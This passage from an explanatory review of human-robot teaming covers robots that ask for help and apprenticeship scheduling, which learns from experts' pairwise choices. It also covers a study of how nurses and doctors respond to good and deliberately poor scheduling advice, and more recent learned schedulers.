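A robot may also need help from a person. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking photographs of objects it had found. When the robot got stuck, the supervisor could set a new waypoint to free it. The researchers compared a robot that never asked for help with one that asked whenever it had made too little progress for a set time. A third robot had learned from past missions to ask when it was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to be useful.

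The robot that learned when to ask explored 678 square metres on average, compared with 596 for the one with the fixed rule and 569 for the one that never asked. It also sent fewer alerts than the fixed rule, 10.7 against 17, and its supervisors reported the lowest workload. Unlike the Lego experiment, this one measured recovery. The robot got going again 11 seconds after an alert, compared with 14 under the fixed rule, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). The robot chose its own route in every session, so the experiment cannot show whether people recover faster from a plan they made themselves.

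In the simulated missions of *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), human intervention improved performance in three of the four scenarios, but the robot did better alone in the other. Experienced operators waited longer before stepping in, which gave the robot time to free itself. A person kept ready to take over must therefore also judge when to leave the robot alone.

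A robot may even choose who helps it when it fails. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), pairs of participants solved Sudoku puzzles while a nursing robot collected medicines. When the robot failed, it picked one of them to stop and help. The work took significantly less time when the robot chose the helper adaptively than when it alternated between the two.

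## Can a machine learn to schedule from experts, and do experts take its advice well?

A machine can learn to imitate an expert scheduler fairly well from a few examples, if somebody tells it what to look at. Shah and Gombolay call this method apprenticeship scheduling because the machine learns from what experts choose to do and what they pass over. Nurses and doctors advised by such a machine accepted most of its good advice and rejected most of its poor advice.

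In the Lego experiments, the researchers knew how long every subtask took and the goal was simply to finish quickly, so they did not need this method. A hospital ward is harder to describe. Conner-Simons (2016) reports in *MIT robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor* that Shah and Gombolay visited hospitals and factories and found that a few workers schedule extremely well but cannot easily pass the skill on. Experts can usually name the factors they consider, such as deadlines or free beds, but find it much harder to explain how they weigh them.

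Asking experts more questions may not help much. In a 2018 journal article, Gombolay and his co-authors describe PTIME, an assistant for arranging meetings whose developers questioned users at length about their preferences. Users accepted only 60% of its suggestions after about a decade of development.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer the expert's goal from their behaviour. The classic algorithm starts with a possible goal, computes the best plan for it, compares that plan with what the expert did, and repeats. Computing the best plan requires assigning a value to every state the work could be in, and scheduling problems have far too many states. Twenty tasks, each finished or unfinished, already give about a million, before counting where everybody is and how much time has passed. In *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2016), Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues therefore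 had the machine learn the expert's choices directly instead of trying to infer the goal.

### Learning from what the expert passes over

The program goes through the record of an expert's schedule one moment at a time, comparing the task the expert chose with each available task the expert passed over. Each task has features, which are numbers such as its deadline or its distance from the worker. For each pair, the program subtracts the passed-over task's features from the chosen task's and labels the result 1, meaning "preferred". It then subtracts the other way round and labels that result 0.

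Suppose tasks A, B and C have deadlines of 10, 20 and 30 minutes and are 2, 1 and 5 metres away, and the expert picks A. Subtracting B's values from A's gives (−10, 1), and subtracting C's from A's gives (−20, −3). These are the positive examples, and their opposites, (10, −1) and (20, 3), are the negative examples. The program does not compare B with C, because the expert's choice does not show which of them should come next.

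From many such examples, the program trains a classifier, *f*, to predict whether the expert would prefer one task to another. To schedule new work, it compares every available task with all the others and picks the one that wins most often:

$$\hat{\tau}^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau_i}\ \sum_{\tau_j} f_{\text{priority}}(\tau_i, \tau_j)$$

Here *f* is 1 if the classifier ranks task *i* above task *j* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of tasks ranked below task *i*.

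The classifier that worked best was a decision tree, which sorts examples by asking yes-or-no questions about them. In the small example above, one question is enough: is the difference in deadlines below zero? The answer is yes for both positive examples and no for both negative ones. No single cut-off for distance separates them. The tree would therefore learn to prefer earlier deadlines, and would rank three new tasks like this:

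| Task | Deadline (min) | Distance (m) | Preferred to | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15 | 4 | E, F | 2 |
| E | 25 | 1 | F | 1 |
| F | 40 | 2 | none | 0 |

The program picks D, although it is the farthest away. One choice is very little evidence of the expert's rule, because the expert might have been adding deadline and distance together, which would also put A first. To distinguish these rules, the program needs examples of the expert's choices in other situations, such as between an urgent task far away and a less urgent one nearby.

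An expert's rule may also depend on the whole situation. For example, distance matters more when workers move slowly. The program appends features of the situation, such as the workers' speed, to each comparison. It cannot subtract them, as it does the features of tasks, because they are the same for every task and the difference would always be zero.

Experts sometimes wait even though a task is available, so the program trains a second classifier on moments when they acted and moments when they did nothing. After finding the highest-ranked task for a worker, the program uses this classifier to decide whether the worker should start that task now or stay idle.

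Because the ranking compares only two tasks at a time, the program can learn from small schedules and apply the result to larger ones. Each decision also provides many training examples, since one choice among 20 tasks gives 19 positive and 19 negative ones. However, the comparisons can be inconsistent. The classifier may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which leaves the three tasks tied with one vote each. Gombolay and his co-authors acknowledge this problem but did not measure how often it occurs.

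### How well does the machine imitate an expert?

Gombolay and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial expert, a program with three rules. If workers moved slowly, it chose tasks by distance and direction. If many tasks needed the same equipment, it prioritized those tasks, allowing for their deadlines. Otherwise, it took the task with the earliest deadline. Each problem had two workers and 20 tasks.

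The artificial expert did nothing at 96% of the recorded moments, so a machine that always waited would be right 96% of the time without learning anything. The researchers therefore scored acting and waiting separately. After training on 85% of the data, the decision tree chose the right task at the right time in 95% of the cases where the expert acted, and correctly waited in 96% of the cases where the expert waited.

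Far less data worked nearly as well. The introduction to the 2018 article reports accuracy of up to 95% after 15 demonstrations. In its detailed results, a tuned decision tree averaged at least 90% on both measures after training on five perfect schedules, or on 15 from an expert who chose wrongly 20% of the time.

This test favoured the machine. It received exactly the features that the artificial expert used, and the expert followed if-then rules, which suit a decision tree. The expert's mistakes were also random, and random mistakes tend to cancel out, whereas the machine would learn a bad habit shared by all the experts as if it were part of their skill. Gombolay and his co-authors argue instead that the randomness made learning harder, because a person who errs usually picks the second- or third-best task.

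In a test with real people, players protected a ship in a training game by launching decoys to lure missiles away. The timing is difficult because a decoy that works against one missile can steer another into the ship. The players worked at or for a research laboratory, and ranged from those with general knowledge of the problem to missile defence professionals. The researchers selected 16 scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile. They trained the machine on successful games from 15 of these and tested it on the remaining one, repeating the process until they had tested it on all 16.

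The machine averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the players, and beat the players' average score in 12 of the 16 scenarios. The printed p-value of 0.011 is too low, because the formula in the 2016 paper leaves out the probability of exactly 12 wins. The correct value is 0.038 for a one-sided test and 0.077 for a two-sided test, so only the one-sided result is below 0.05.

The comparison also gives little evidence of how the machine would do against the best experts. The machine learned only from games in which the player had saved the ship, but the researchers compared it with the average of everyone who had played, including those who had lost. Some of its advantage therefore comes from learning only from winning games. The machine would still be useful for training weaker players, as the researchers propose.

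### Speeding up an exact search

A scheduler that learns by imitating experts also picks up their weaknesses, but its schedule can be a good starting point for an exact solver, which finds the best schedule. The solver splits the problem into smaller and smaller cases and calculates the best result that each could possibly give. If it already has a good schedule, it can discard every case that cannot produce a better one. Gombolay and his co-authors used the learned scheduler to produce that first schedule, checking each step against the problem's most important constraints.

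They trained the scheduler on a ship-defence scenario with 10 missiles. On average, the combined method found the optimum 4.6 times faster than the solver alone for 10 missiles, 7.9 times for 15, and 9.5 times for 20. With this method, an expert's mistakes slow the search but do not make the final schedule worse.

How good the first schedule must be to save time depends on the problem. In further tests on artificial problems where deadlines mattered most, it had to be within about 12% to 14% of the optimum. Where travel mattered most, it could be at least 34% worse than the optimum and still help.

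The method also requires someone to define exactly what makes a schedule good. That is possible in a game with a points system, or in a factory where the goal is to minimise makespan. On a hospital ward, nobody knows exactly what the nurses in charge are trying to optimise, so the machine can only imitate them.

### Nurses, doctors and deliberately bad advice

On a labour ward, a resource nurse assigns nurses to patients and patients to rooms. At the Boston hospital where Shah and Gombolay worked, the resource nurse coordinates about 10 nurses, 20 patients and 20 rooms. Seven resource nurses played a simulation of the ward for two and a half hours, which covered 60 simulated hours and produced more than 3,000 decisions. The researchers trained an apprentice scheduler on these decisions.

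Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, then tested how medical staff respond to the system's advice. They worried that people might trust a robot too much. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, all the participants in a staged fire followed a robot guide, even when it led them along unsafe routes or appeared to malfunction.

Twenty-four nurses and doctors, none of whom had helped to train the scheduler, played four ten-minute rounds of the simulation. A Nao, a small humanoid robot, gave the advice in two rounds, and the computer gave it in the other two. Both used the same synthetic voice and showed the advice as text. Participants accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click.

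Each adviser gave good advice in one round and poor advice in another, and nobody told the participants which was which. Good advice was the option the scheduler ranked highest, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who had none. Poor advice was the option it ranked lowest, which was sometimes unwise and sometimes impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room.

| Adviser | Good advice accepted | Poor advice accepted |
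|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

Neither difference between the robot and the computer was statistically significant. But with so few errors, the data are compatible with people accepting poor advice up to about nine percentage points more often from a robot than from a computer, so they don't show that robots are harmless as advisers. The true uncertainty is larger, because the decisions came from only 24 people.

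Gombolay and colleagues also claim that the robot helped people adjust when the quality of the advice changed halfway through the session. The evidence for this is very thin. In the round after the change, participants wrongly accepted poor advice nine times from the computer and seven times from the robot. They wrongly rejected good advice from each the same number of times.

The paper's counts suggest a simpler pattern. Participants accepted about 15% of the poor advice in their first round of it and about 8% in their second. It made little difference whether they had received good advice beforehand. People seem to have needed some experience of poor advice to become good at spotting it, whoever gave it, and a system that is usually right gives its users little of that experience.

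Participants rated their trust in the adviser at 5.17 on a seven-point scale when its advice was good and 3.22 when it was bad, and they trusted the robot and the computer about equally. They liked the robot better on 7 of 37 questions, including whether it could be a friend, and preferred the computer on none. On three questions, such as whether the system was deceptive, the quality of the advice affected their opinion of the robot less than their opinion of the computer. Gombolay and colleagues welcome this as tolerance of errors, but in a hospital it could just as well be a danger, since staff ought to think less of an adviser that keeps making mistakes.

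### Advising is not assigning

In the Lego experiments, the team carried out whatever the robot decided. On the simulated ward, a nurse or doctor had to agree before anything happened, and so kept the scheduling authority. Shah told Conner-Simons that the aim was not to build robots that make decisions entirely on their own.

Suppose a scheduler makes 100 decisions, 10 of them poor. If it assigns the work, all 10 take effect. If it only advises, and people respond as they did to the robot, they accept one or two of the poor decisions and about 81 of the 90 good ones, and must replace the rest with their own. Somebody must judge all 100 suggestions, so advice saves people less work than assignment does. But judging each suggestion may help them keep track of the ward, which people can fail to do when a robot assigns everything.

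The rejection of poor advice matters more than the 90% acceptance of good advice, which is the study's best-known result. Somebody who clicked "accept" every time would accept 100% of the good advice but offer no protection against the poor advice. Accepting poor advice can also do more harm than rejecting good advice. An experienced nurse who rejects good advice falls back on her own judgement, which the machine was imitating. If she accepts poor advice, a patient may end up in the wrong room or with an overloaded nurse.

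However, the rejection rate probably overstates how well experts would catch bad advice in practice. The researchers created poor advice by picking the worst option on the scheduler's list, and some of it was obviously impossible. A real scheduler's mistakes would be options it ranked first, which are likely to look plausible.

One such mistake was accidental. A room on the ward had cardiac monitoring equipment, but nobody had included this among the features, so the scheduler sometimes suggested a less suitable room for patients with heart problems. The nurses noticed, and the researchers learned about the equipment from them only later.

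The main limit of apprenticeship scheduling is that it depends on experts to supply the right features. Gombolay and his co-authors state this requirement and consider it reasonable because experts are good at naming features. But the experts had not mentioned the monitoring equipment until the advice went wrong. Gombolay told Conner-Simons that the robot could learn to schedule a ward "just by watching humans doing the different tasks", which leaves out the need for experts to name the features.

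Gombolay and colleagues also tried the robot on the real ward, for three hours with three users. It read the whiteboard through its camera, with people confirming what it had read, and answered spoken questions such as where to move a patient. Seven of ten questions led to a successful exchange, and the other three failed because of background noise. The users were positive, and two suggested using the robot for training. The pilot showed that the system could run on a ward, but it did not measure whether the system improved care or saved nurses time. It also did not test the original idea of a robot that takes the initiative, because the robot spoke only when asked a question.

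### Learned schedulers since then

Many recent systems learn from computers rather than from human experts. In *SADCHER*, Bichler, Matoses Gimenez and Alonso-Mora (2025) trained a neural network on an exact solver's solutions to 250,000 small problems, each with three robots and eight tasks. The network scores every pairing of robot and task, and a matching step then turns the scores into a workable assignment. The network also has a separate output for waiting, much like the second classifier in apprenticeship scheduling. The system did better than other learned and rule-based schedulers on new problems with small and medium-sized teams.

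*Learning to Plan & Schedule with Reinforcement-Learned Bimanual Robot Skills* (2025) also replaces the human expert. A program with information the robot lacks generates successful sequences of actions for two robot arms, including moments when one arm waits, and the scheduler learns from these sequences. In *ScheduleGen* (2026), an exact optimiser coordinates several arms to produce examples, and the arms learn to carry out the tasks from them. The trained robots succeeded in 50% to 80% of trials across eight real-world versions of the tasks.

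A solver can supply far more examples than a few busy nurses can, and its examples are optimal. But it can only solve a problem that somebody has fully specified, so systems that learn from its examples cannot learn knowledge that experts have never put into words.

Other researchers have worked on making learned rules readable, which would help a person who has to judge a machine's advice. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a system that writes its policy as a short program that uses concepts people understand to choose between established scheduling rules. Je-Gal and Lee (2026), in *Factorized Scheduling Principle*, kept the method of giving each task a priority score and picking the highest. Their score is the sum of simple parts, each depending on one or two features. They found that the learned rules also worked on systems of other sizes without retraining.

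Schedulers have also begun to account more for the people in the team. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) deals with teams in which people supervise robots, and treats a person's skill, workload and fatigue as affecting how much they can help.

Shah's recent work uses a system that learns from the co-worker rather than from an expert scheduler. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) describes how the system records how a person moves and how long they take over each task, updating its estimates every time the team repeats the job. It then plans who does what and how the robot should move, so that the team finishes quickly and the two stay out of each other's way. In a study with 32 people, it made teams more efficient and fluent and kept the robot farther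 from the person than systems that did not adapt, and people preferred it.

The system varies each person's tasks in the early rounds to learn what they are good at, even if this makes the schedule worse for a while. A worker may therefore start with tasks that suit them badly, and the system decides how long to keep experimenting.
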